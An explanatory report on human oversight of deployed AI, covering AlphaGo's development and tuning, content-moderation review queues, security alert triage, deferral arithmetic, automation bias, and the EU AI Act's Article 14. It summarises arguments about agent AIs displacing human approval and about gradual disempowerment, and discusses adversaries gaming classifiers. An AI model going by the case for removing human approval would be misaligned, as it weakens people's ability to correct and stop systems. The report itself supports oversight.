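# Human oversight in deployed AI systems: evidence from game-playing, content moderation and security monitoring

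## What people do in a deployed AI system

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to watch the system while it runs and to step in when something goes wrong. Any company that deploys one has to decide how much of this work to pay for, and who chooses the training data, sets the thresholds and hears the complaints. Christopher Mims, a technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal, argued in November 2017 that the best AI systems, whether they play Go or look out for Russian influence operations, "require humans to play an active role in their creation, tending and operation". Fox Business syndicated his column as *Without Humans, Artificial Intelligence Is Still Pretty Stupid*.

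Go gets that one clause. Mims named no program and no match, and he did not say what the people around a Go program do. Most of his evidence came from content moderation. Facebook was trying out a service against revenge porn in which users sent the company their own nude pictures so that it could block copies, and a person had to look at each picture first, because otherwise anyone could use the service to take down legitimate images. At Google, people had reviewed more than a million videos by hand to train a filter for extremist content on YouTube. Google said the filter could take down 83% of such videos before any person flagged them, and Mims wrote that the other 17% needed people. (A video that no user had flagged may still have passed a reviewer before it came down, so the 83% tells us who found the video and not necessarily who decided what to do with it.)

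When Mims discussed security, he meant fraud and influence operations, not break-ins to computer networks. Panos Ipeirotis, a New York University professor who consults with banks, told him that bank staff once read every email in search of fraud but now investigate only those that software flags. Mims also argued that any system with opponents needs constant human attention, because someone who outsmarts an algorithm can repeat the trick on an enormous scale, while people can spot a pattern from very little information. This is probably the column's best argument, and it should also apply to Go programs, though Mims did not say so.

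Mims's report that Facebook would add 10,000 content moderators to the 10,000 it already employed needs correcting. On the company's third-quarter earnings call in 2017, Mark Zuckerberg said that about 10,000 people worked on "safety and security", and moderators were an unstated part of that number. He said he planned to double it, partly to enforce the site's rules and partly to review advertisements. CBS News, in *Facebook Says Security Is "More Important Than Maximizing Our Profits"*, added that the total would include contractors. Zuckerberg also warned investors that the spending would significantly reduce profits, which is one reason to ask whether these workers are necessary.

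### Tuning, review and operation

Mims did not define "creation, tending and operation", and the terms overlap. It is clearer to divide human work by what the person works on. Tuning means working on a system's data, settings, thresholds and rules, before launch or between versions, as with the million YouTube videos. Review means checking individual outputs, before they take effect or on appeal, as when a bank employee reads a flagged email. Operation means running a live system, which includes watching it, handling exceptions and stopping it.

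A system might need people for one of these jobs but work well without them for another, so Mims's claim is several claims. But one job can also help with another. Reviewers' verdicts on YouTube videos can be used to further train the filter, so a company that dismisses its reviewers loses new training labels as well as the checks.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction with a hospital example. A radiologist does real-time oversight by correcting an AI-written report for one patient, while a designer does systemic oversight by tracking the system's results over many patients and retraining it when its accuracy drifts. They add a compliance layer, in which an officer who does neither job can order the retraining.

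Deployed systems also differ in whether they can act without a person. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make a decision before the system acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. It points to two neighbouring levels on an older scale of automation. At the first, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At the second, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. If the person falls asleep, the computer does nothing at the first level but carries out its suggestion at the second.

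Common usage is looser than this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three traditions: aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In machine learning, even a person who labels training data counts as in the loop. Mims used the phrase in roughly that broad sense.

People on the loop need not be watching when the system makes a decision. Baum and Laux include those who read the logs once a week and adjust the system, and those who set its limits in advance. Their example is a car that brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. Someone who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity still has a kind of control over what the car does, provided they can look at the results and change the setting again. Some tuning is therefore also a way of overseeing a live system.

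Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee oversight. Each decision may need that person's approval, but someone who clicks "approve" on every case checks nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. Their argument rests on definitions, so evidence is needed to show how often it holds in practice.

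### A move, a post and an alert

A Go program chooses each move from the position on the board. A neural network proposes candidate moves and estimates who is winning, a search plays out the likely continuations, and the program picks the move that comes out best. People have already designed the network and decided whether it would learn from human games, from self-play (games against copies of itself) or, as with the original AlphaGo, from both. They have also set how long the program may spend on a move and how bad its position must look before it resigns.

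During the match, a person may read the program's move off a screen and put the stone on the board. This person is a gate, since no move reaches the board without them, but they have no authority to play a different one. They are an unusually clear case of a human in the loop who reviews nothing. Other people operate the machine, watch for crashes, and can restart it or concede. Nobody reviews the moves, and a team that did would be entering a human and a program as a combined player.

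Several groups of people help determine what happens to a reported post on Facebook. Policy staff write the rules, and engineers train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break them. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a post by itself when a violation is nearly certain, and it sends less certain cases to review teams. Engineers call this rule deferral. Meta ranks the posts awaiting human review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate the rules.

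Suppose our post could be either bullying or a joke between friends. Meta's *How review teams work* (November 2024), which predates the company's replacement of reviewers, describes what happens next. The post goes to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, who decides whether it breaks the rules and can pass a hard case to specialists. The reviewer is in the loop for the removal, but the post normally stays visible while it waits, so a long queue has the same effect as a decision to leave it up.

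The next stage is the appeal, which Facebook first allowed for decisions on individual posts in 2018 (*Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*). In addition to the company's own review, the Oversight Board, an independent body, hears appeals against decisions to remove a post or leave it up, according to committee testimony on openparliament.ca. An appeal can restore a post, but by then the removal has already had some of its effect.

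If the classifier had given the same post a higher score, the system would have removed it before any reviewer saw it. Whoever sets the threshold for automatic removal therefore decides how many posts a person reviews before any removal, and can change that number overnight without changing the written rules.

Network alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Suppose an employee's account logs in at three in the morning from a country she has never worked in and starts copying files. Monitoring software records the events, and a detection rule raises an alert. Someone wrote that rule, and someone else has probably adjusted it since. An analyst reviews the alert and closes it if the employee is travelling. If she isn't, an investigator searches the records of other machines to see how far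 the intruder has got.

The team then contains the intrusion by disabling the account and cutting the affected machines off from the network. Some organisations require a person to authorise this step. Others let software isolate a machine at once and leave an analyst to release it if the alarm was false. The choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. A few minutes' delay may be all an intruder needs, but isolating the wrong server can stop a hospital ward or a factory. Afterwards the team tunes the detection rule based on what it found.

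These settings also differ in how people learn that a decision was wrong. A Go game has an undisputed winner. In content moderation, whether a removal was right depends on rules that people may disagree about, and in security monitoring, a missed intrusion may never be discovered.

### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a harmless item that the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. Suppose a classifier checks 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 really are harmful (the numbers are invented):

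| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,980 (false positives) | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here 900 of 2,880, or about 31%.

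Overall accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare. The classifier labels 97.9% of all posts correctly, but more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong, and a program that flagged nothing would label 99% of posts correctly.

Precision also falls with the base rate, even if the classifier does not change. If only 100 of the 100,000 posts were harmful, the same classifier would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 1,998 others, for a precision of about 4%. A SOC that looks for rare intrusions often has this problem. Its engineers can require stronger evidence for an alert, but the SOC will then usually miss more attacks. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe the same trade-off for skin cancer in *Humans in the Loop*, where a program that catches more cancerous lesions will typically also call more benign ones cancerous.

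Precision is fairly easy to measure, because someone can check the flagged items, but recall is much harder. In the table, a company would have to search 97,120 unflagged posts to find the 100 harmful ones, roughly one in 970. Judging from the column, Google's 83% is not a recall figure, because neither share would include a video that both the filter and users missed.

### Three reasons to keep a person

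Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely say what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, including slowing a system down and protecting jobs. The three that matter most here are correcting errors, being accountable, and acting as a backstop when the system fails.

Human reviewers can reduce a system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and, if they did not respond, to start taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved. A later audit found that 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. Precision was therefore 7% without a reviewer and 56% with one.

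That is a big difference, but it did not come from an experiment, so the reviewed cases may have been different to begin with. An error rate among accusations also does not measure the fraud that both arrangements missed. Even with review, 44% of accusations were wrong, which is still a high error rate. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes. If measurements show that a system makes fewer mistakes alone than with a reviewer, reducing mistakes is no longer a reason to keep the reviewer.

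**Someone answerable for the decision.** A person accused of fraud may reasonably want a human being who has to explain the accusation and can withdraw it, even if the software is right more often than any official. Making someone answer for decisions they cannot change undermines this reason for human oversight. Crootof and colleagues hold that someone with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision can fairly bear responsibility for it. Someone without these may take the blame that belongs to whoever designed or bought the system, a role the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

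In 2020, Britain's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school grades, and about 40% of students got lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Accountability does not always require a human in the loop, though, because a manager with real authority over a system could answer for it without approving each decision.

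**People can notice that the system or its rules have gone wrong.** In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who had to judge the alarm, decided that it was probably false, partly because five missiles were so few for a real attack. He was right. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* recounts this case but warns against relying on it too heavily, because it is only one case, nobody hears about the times when warning systems correctly stayed silent, and better work on the classifier beforehand might have prevented the alarm.

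Rules can fail, just as sensors can. Under Meta's guidance to reviewers, a word with a history as a racial slur can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another. If a rule banned the word outright, a classifier could apply it without error and still take down posts that used the word for self-empowerment. A count like the one in the table would not reveal this problem, because it uses the rule as its standard. Somebody has to read posts and ask whether the rule makes sense. They may not need to read every post, but they need to see enough ordinary cases to recognise a strange one, and they need the authority to get the rule changed.

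## Theory: when a human check should reduce errors

Of the three reasons for keeping a person involved, correcting errors is the easiest to test with arithmetic. A reviewer's value depends on how many of the machine's flags are wrong, how often the reviewer misjudges those flags, and how much the review costs. Even rough guesses at these numbers are enough to rule out some common arrangements before any experiment.

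### Rare attacks and false alarms

Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist then at Ericsson, did the arithmetic for network security. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small office network with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are hostile. Precision then follows from Bayes' theorem:

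precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (0.00002 in this office), d is recall, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless records that set off the detector.

If the detector has perfect recall (d = 1) and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 10 harmless records raise an alarm alongside the 20 hostile ones, so two-thirds of alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which would be excellent for many medical tests, about 1,000 harmless records raise an alarm and only 2% of alarms are real. Recall matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are real even if the detector catches only 70% of hostile records.

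Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten, so the worse detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day. One security officer could probably investigate that many, but Axelsson worried that the officer would stop bothering because nearly every alarm would be false. The arithmetic follows from his assumptions, but this prediction is less certain. He knew of no experiments on how people who watch for intrusions respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false.

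A careful analyst could raise precision from 2% to 29% by recognising both intrusions and dismissing 95 of the 100 false alarms, which would leave seven cases, two of them real. This works only if the analyst reads the later alarms as carefully as the early ones.

Axelsson expected the base rate to fall further, since faster computers write more records and intrusions were unlikely to grow as quickly. His percentages describe an imaginary office from a quarter of a century ago, not a modern SOC, but the formula still applies. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) revisited it in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and argued that researchers should analyse false alarms as deeply as real detections. This supports tuning, because finding out why a harmless event keeps raising alarms can lower the false-alarm rate permanently, while dismissing an alarm doesn't stop it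 from recurring.

### A reviewer for a million posts

Harmful posts are much more common than hostile log records, so moderation is an easier case. In another invented example, 1% of a million posts break the rules, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless posts. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 violating posts and 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones. If the company removes every flagged post, more than half of its removals are mistakes.

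Suppose a reviewer reads each flagged post before it is removed and is wrong 5% of the time, whatever the classifier decided. The reviewer upholds 495 of the 9,900 wrong flags, so wrong removals fall by 95%. The reviewer also clears 450 of the 9,000 violating posts that were flagged, which lowers recall from 90% to 85.5%. The 1,000 violating posts that the classifier missed never reach the reviewer. At 30 seconds each, the 18,900 reviews take 157.5 hours, or about a minute for every wrong removal prevented.

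This result depends mostly on the assumption that the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time whatever the classifier decided. If the reviewer instead accepts half of the wrong flags, 4,950 wrong removals remain, ten times as many, and the reviews still take 157.5 hours. The company might not notice, because the same reviewer could still be wrong only 5% of the time when tested on a random sample of posts with no flags attached. That test doesn't measure the error rate that matters here, which is how often the reviewer is wrong when the classifier is wrong.

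A reviewer may approve a wrong flag because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Giving a flag some weight is reasonable, since it is often good evidence. It becomes a bias when the reviewer has enough information to see that the flag is wrong but approves it anyway. The reviewer may also be wrong for the same reason as the classifier. For example, both may misjudge a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, particularly if neither has the surrounding conversation.

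A company can test whether reviewers misjudge flagged posts because they see the flag or because they lack context or time. It can mix some flagged posts with unflagged ones and hide which is which. If reviewers then do better on the flagged posts, the company should hide the flag. If they do just as badly, hiding it won't help, and they need more context or time.

Even the reviewer who accepts half the wrong flags may be worth having. If they approve all the correct ones, the classifier and reviewer together make 5,950 mistakes, including the 1,000 missed posts, compared with 10,900 for the classifier alone. Automation bias makes review less valuable, but not worthless unless the reviewer accepts nearly everything.

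### When to send a case to a person

Companies rarely have people check every decision, so they need a rule for choosing cases. Let m be the chance that the machine is wrong about a case and h the chance that the person is. Let C be the cost of a wrong decision and r the cost of a review, including any harm done while the case waits. If the machine decides, the expected cost is m × C. If a person decides, it is h × C + r. The person is the cheaper choice when h × C + r is less than m × C, which rearranges to:

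(m − h) × C > r

Under the deferral rule, a system sends a case to a person when the resulting reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the review.

Among the flagged posts in our example, the machine is wrong 52% of the time and the careful reviewer 5%. If a review costs 20 cents, it pays for itself whenever a mistake costs more than about 42 cents. Among the unflagged posts, the machine is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The reviewer would be wrong more often, so m − h is negative, and the more a mistake costs, the stronger the case against sending all of these posts to the reviewer.

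In the same example, the reviewer reduces errors despite being less accurate than the classifier on average. Working alone on all million posts, the classifier would make 10,900 mistakes (about 1.1%) and the reviewer 50,000 (5%). Together they make 1,945, because the reviewer sees only the posts where the classifier is often wrong, and usually judges those correctly. If the company gave the reviewer an independent final say on every post, the total would rise to 50,000.

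The table shows the effect of improving the classifier by lowering only its false-positive rate. Recall stays at 90%, and the reviewer is as careful as before.

| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Number of wrong flags | Wrong removals the reviewer prevents | Violating posts the reviewer lets off |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,405 | 450 |
| 0.1% | 990 | about 940 | 450 |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 94 | 450 |

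With the best classifier, the reviewer prevents 94 mistakes and makes 450 new ones. Even before counting the reviewer's wages, the review is worthwhile only if a wrong removal is nearly five times as bad as a violating post left up. The simple rule treats the two mistakes as equally bad, so when they aren't, each needs its own weight. If they are equally bad, the break-even point is a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. A company that measured the benefit of its reviewers three years ago can't assume that it still holds.

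The company should usually send reviewers fewer cases, chosen for their difficulty or the harm a mistake would do. Reviewers will probably get more than 5% of these wrong, so the company has to measure their error rate again on the new mix.

The company also has to estimate m for each case, and usually takes the estimate from the classifier's own confidence score. This fails when the classifier is confident and wrong. An opponent who has found a working trick will produce such cases, and under the rule, those cases won't reach the people who might spot the trick. In any system with opponents, it therefore makes sense for people to review a random sample of the cases that the rule would leave to the machine. Most of those reviews will change nothing, but they are one of the few ways to learn that the scores are wrong.

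Security teams can also wait before acting on an alarm. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alarm is costly because so many are false, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper analyses "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. Waiting can cost less than an analyst's time, but it also gives a real intruder more time to act.

### Arguments against relying on oversight

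The deferral rule assumes the company can look up the person's error rate. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial process control, argued that automating a job changes how well people do what is left of it. Designers automate a task because operators make mistakes, then ask the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. They also lose skills they no longer practise, although how much they lose has to be measured. Yet they need more skill than before when they take over, because something unusual has gone wrong.

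In the rule, h may rise as m falls. Bainbridge's argument implies that experts may get worse at the hard cases when a company automates the easy ones, because the easy cases may be where they get their practice. The company could pay them to practise instead of removing them, and count that as part of the cost of review.

Ben Green makes a political objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He counted more than 40 government policies that call for some human oversight or involvement. According to the summary in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), Green argues that such policies generally leave the basic flaws of controversial government algorithms in place, and that they also make the algorithms look legitimate and protect agencies and vendors from blame. An agency can justify buying a doubtful system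 by promising that an official will check each result, and that official becomes the "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame when a result is wrong.

This problem is less serious when the agency can show how many mistakes its reviewers catch and what happens to those mistakes afterwards. Green would move the burden from individual overseers to institutions, which seems right to the extent that only an institution can measure reviewers' performance or withdraw a bad system.

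Crootof and colleagues call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A policymaker notices that an algorithm lacks some ability, such as judging context, adds a human who has it, and assumes that the combination will have the strengths of both. Our reviewer who accepts half the wrong flags may be good at judging context but not use that ability when a flag is on the screen.

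Crootof and colleagues want regulators to regulate the human and the machine as one system, as they think regulators already do with some success for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. For a moderation system, this would mean examining the reviewer's screen, hourly caseload and training, as well as the classifier. Crootof and colleagues do not conclude that the machine should decide alone, and they say they disagree among themselves about when it should.

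In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern makes an economic argument about "tool AIs", which only advise while a person approves and carries out each action, and "agent AIs", which act by themselves. Gwern argues that human approval makes a system slower, and increasingly so compared with an agent AI. The argument relies on Amdahl's law, an engineering rule that speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of its decisions.

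If a machine takes 10 seconds on a case and a human reviewer takes 30, removing the reviewer makes the process four times as fast. If engineers first cut the machine's time to one second, removing the reviewer makes it 31 times as fast. The temptation to remove the reviewer therefore grows as the machine gets faster, even if the reviewer is still catching mistakes.

Gwern also thinks that requiring human approval makes a system less intelligent, because a system that can act on its own can choose which data to collect and learn from the results. It can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as one that can only advise. This is plausible if only the system's eventual performance matters, but it leaves out the harm the system could do while learning. For example, a security program could learn which of a hospital's servers are safe to isolate by isolating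 them, but its mistakes could disrupt the hospital's work.

Gwern's point about speed is harder to answer, but it applies more to some arrangements than others. In the moderation example, only 1.9% of posts wait for a person, and the classifier handles the rest at once. Gwern's argument is strong where every action needs approval or an intruder moves faster than any analyst. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change, but expects the pressure to continue.

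### Better set-ups, and people who can refuse

One reply to the critics is that they are describing bad designs. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three set-ups by modelling the person as an "oracle", which in the theory of computation is an outside source that a program can consult for answers. In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the process but can't otherwise change its result. In endpoint action, the machine does its work and then the person makes a single decision, which is the result. In involved interaction, the machine can consult the person any number of times, and each answer can change what it does next.

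They illustrate this with route planning. A driver who can only take or ignore the suggested route is monitoring trivially. If the program offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most economical, the driver acts at the endpoint. If the driver types that they want to visit a sibling, the program might ask when they are going and what they need to bring, then suggest the train.

The set-ups tend to fail in different ways. People who can only press "stop" are prone to automation bias and fatigue, and may lack the courage to press it. A check at the endpoint depends on one decision, which an unclear screen or a late warning can spoil. Long exchanges tire people, let small biases build up, and can look like close supervision even when the person's many answers hardly affect the result.

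One of the paper's examples is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, although the alarm system there was not AI. The alarm detected the fire, but the message to the monitoring office did not give the fire's location. The employee on duty was working alone on their third day in the job. A guard went to check the wrong attic, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade. A clearer message and better training would probably have helped more than a more attentive employee. Only one of the paper's five categories of failure concerns the person in the loop. The others concern the machine, the workflow, the interface and outside pressures such as bad laws.

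Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action in high-stakes uses, and ideally involved interaction, because a person who can intervene at many stages has more chances to notice a problem and more power to correct it. This is a good argument about what is possible, but they did not test it on people. The oracle in their model answers instantly and doesn't get tired, and they acknowledge that humans are different. Interaction also takes much more time. If each of our 18,900 flagged posts needed ten half-minute exchanges, review would take 1,575 hours instead of 157.5.

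Long exchanges between a person and a machine also make it harder to assign responsibility. It is fairly easy to establish what a person did when they made one decision at the end, but when the person and the machine influenced each other throughout, it may be impossible to say whose contribution caused the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues think this trade-off is unavoidable, and they warn courts against blaming the person by default.

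A second reply concerns institutions more than individual decisions. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to run them, and that this protection weakens as AI takes over the work. Human staff can object to an order, leak it or refuse to carry it out. If a government pressed a platform to remove posts that criticise it, a thousand moderators would have to go along, and some might talk to a journalist. If a classifier did the moderating, a few engineers could change the rule without telling anyone else.

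If this is right, a person can be worth keeping even when they correct no errors, a benefit the deferral rule doesn't measure. But institutions have done terrible things with the full cooperation of their staff, and a contractor who has 30 seconds per post and could lose the job for missing a target is not in a good position to resist. The argument is therefore much stronger for keeping people who understand what the system is doing and can safely refuse than for keeping people who just click "approve".

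### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

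A reviewer could pass a course on automation bias and still accept half of the wrong flags, because knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate for the overseer, although a regulator could reasonably ask for one as evidence that oversight is effective. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as their example of how not to regulate a human-in-the-loop system.

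Courts may treat a decision as automated even if a human nominally made it, at least under data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by machine. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score on which a lender relied heavily as a solely automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues see this as an endpoint action that had turned into trivial monitoring, because the person at the lender considered only the score.

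The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the slow setup of national oversight bodies. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. A system already on the market before its date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

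Article 14 will probably never apply to most of the systems in this report. *AI Act*, the Commission's overview of the law, does not include content moderation, network security or playing Go among the high-risk uses it describes. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms' moderation. Security tools come closest, because the list includes safety components of critical infrastructure. But the 2026 amendment limits safety components to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, and a recital in the original Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

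Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring, performance evaluation and task allocation among the uses in Annex III of the Act. A program that scores moderators on their speed could therefore need human oversight under Article 14, even though the classifier whose flags they check would not.

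## Tests of game-playing systems with and without human input

The deferral rule depends on the machine's error rate and the person's, which companies rarely know. The comparison is much easier in games. Researchers can remove one human contribution, such as a library of human games or a hand-chosen setting, have the versions with and without it play each other a few hundred times, and count the wins. The winner is clear, mistakes harm no one, and researchers can run as many games as they can pay for.

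Researchers usually convert wins into Elo points, a rating scale from chess. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games, and a lead of 200 points about 76%. These figures describe results only against the opponents tested. A program that beat all of them may still lose to a new one, and this mattered a great deal in Go.

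### What people gave AlphaGo

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used human knowledge at nearly every stage of the original AlphaGo. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report that they first trained a neural network, the policy network, on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server. The network learned to predict the move the human had played, and got 57% right on positions it had not seen before.

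The researchers then let a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and reinforced the moves that led to wins. The self-play copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated people. The researchers also used its games to train a value network, which predicts the winner from a position. They took 30 million positions, each from a different game, because a network trained on many positions from each human game had memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

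During a match, AlphaGo combines the networks in a tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result that the move has led to so far. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that a strong human might play and shifts towards those that work out well. At the end of each line it scores the position:

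V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here v is the value network's estimate, and z is the result of a rollout, in which a much faster and cruder policy plays the game out to the end. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, which gives v and z equal weight. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

The policy network trained to imitate people worked better in this search than the stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network had learned to concentrate on the single best one.

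The programmers also gave the networks facts that a human player would look for, such as how many stones a move would capture and whether it would work as a ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board. Without 28 of the policy network's 48 inputs, including these, AlphaGo won 40% of its games against the full version. People also chose the search settings and set the program to resign when it estimated its chance of winning at less than 10%.

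In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match, although Fan won two of five faster informal games. He then played against AlphaGo for DeepMind to look for its weaknesses. He is also a co-author of the 2017 paper on its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which credits him with work on how the team evaluated the program. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, placed its stones on the board when it later played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

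### Automatic tuning and a lost game

Manual tuning was one of the first human tasks to be reduced. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains that the team first tried changing the settings one at a time. Testing one value took 1,000 games, or about 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days.

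They replaced this with Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model estimates the win rate for any combination of settings, and how uncertain each estimate is. The optimiser uses the model to choose the combination with the largest expected improvement over the best so far, runs 50 games with it, and updates the model. Fifty games give a rough estimate (the standard error is about seven percentage points when the players are equal), but the model pools the results of all the trials.

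In two rounds before the Lee match, automatic tuning of the search settings raised AlphaGo's win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% (94 Elo points) and 64.4% (103 points). With a tuned schedule for dividing its thinking time, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move. The paper's abstract reports 66.5% as the gain from tuning the program before the match, but the body reports that number only for the time schedule. Gains were larger for the fast versions of AlphaGo that generated training data, at 129 to 300 Elo points, because people knew little about which settings suited such short thinking times.

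The best values were very different from the ones people had chosen, and some worked only in combination, so changing one setting at a time would not have found them. People still decided which settings the optimiser could change and wrote the formulas that contained them. One formula let the balance between the value network and rollouts change during the game. Its settings were so closely linked that they were hard for the optimiser to tune together. The researchers saw in a plot of the results that all the good combinations gave nearly the same balance at around move 150, and they rewrote the formula around that move, which solved the problem.

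The tuned program beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016. Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move in the centre, move 78. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79 but did not detect it until around move 87. The tuning had relied on games between versions of AlphaGo, which are unlikely to expose a weakness that all the versions share. A single loss can't establish that a shared weakness was the cause, but it gave DeepMind a reason to look for different kinds of opponents.

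### Removing the human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. The paper came out in October 2017, a month before Mims argued that the best Go programs need people. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. In each position it ran a search, and its network then learned to predict the move the search selected and the eventual winner. As the network improved, the search became stronger and gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as arguably the strongest Go player in history.

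The famous 100–0 score is not a clean test of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate comparisons, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added roughly another 600. Two other results come closer to isolating the human contribution:

| Opponent | What people had supplied | Result for AlphaGo Zero |
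|---|---|---|
| Network with the same design | All its training games | Stronger within 24 hours of training |
| AlphaGo Master | Games to start from, handcrafted inputs and rollouts | Won 89 games to 11 |

The network trained only on human games was stronger at first than the one trained by self-play, and it remained better at predicting human moves. AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. It lacked several kinds of human input that Master had, so the score doesn't measure how much harm the human games did on their own. The result does show that a program without human games could become much stronger than one that had them.

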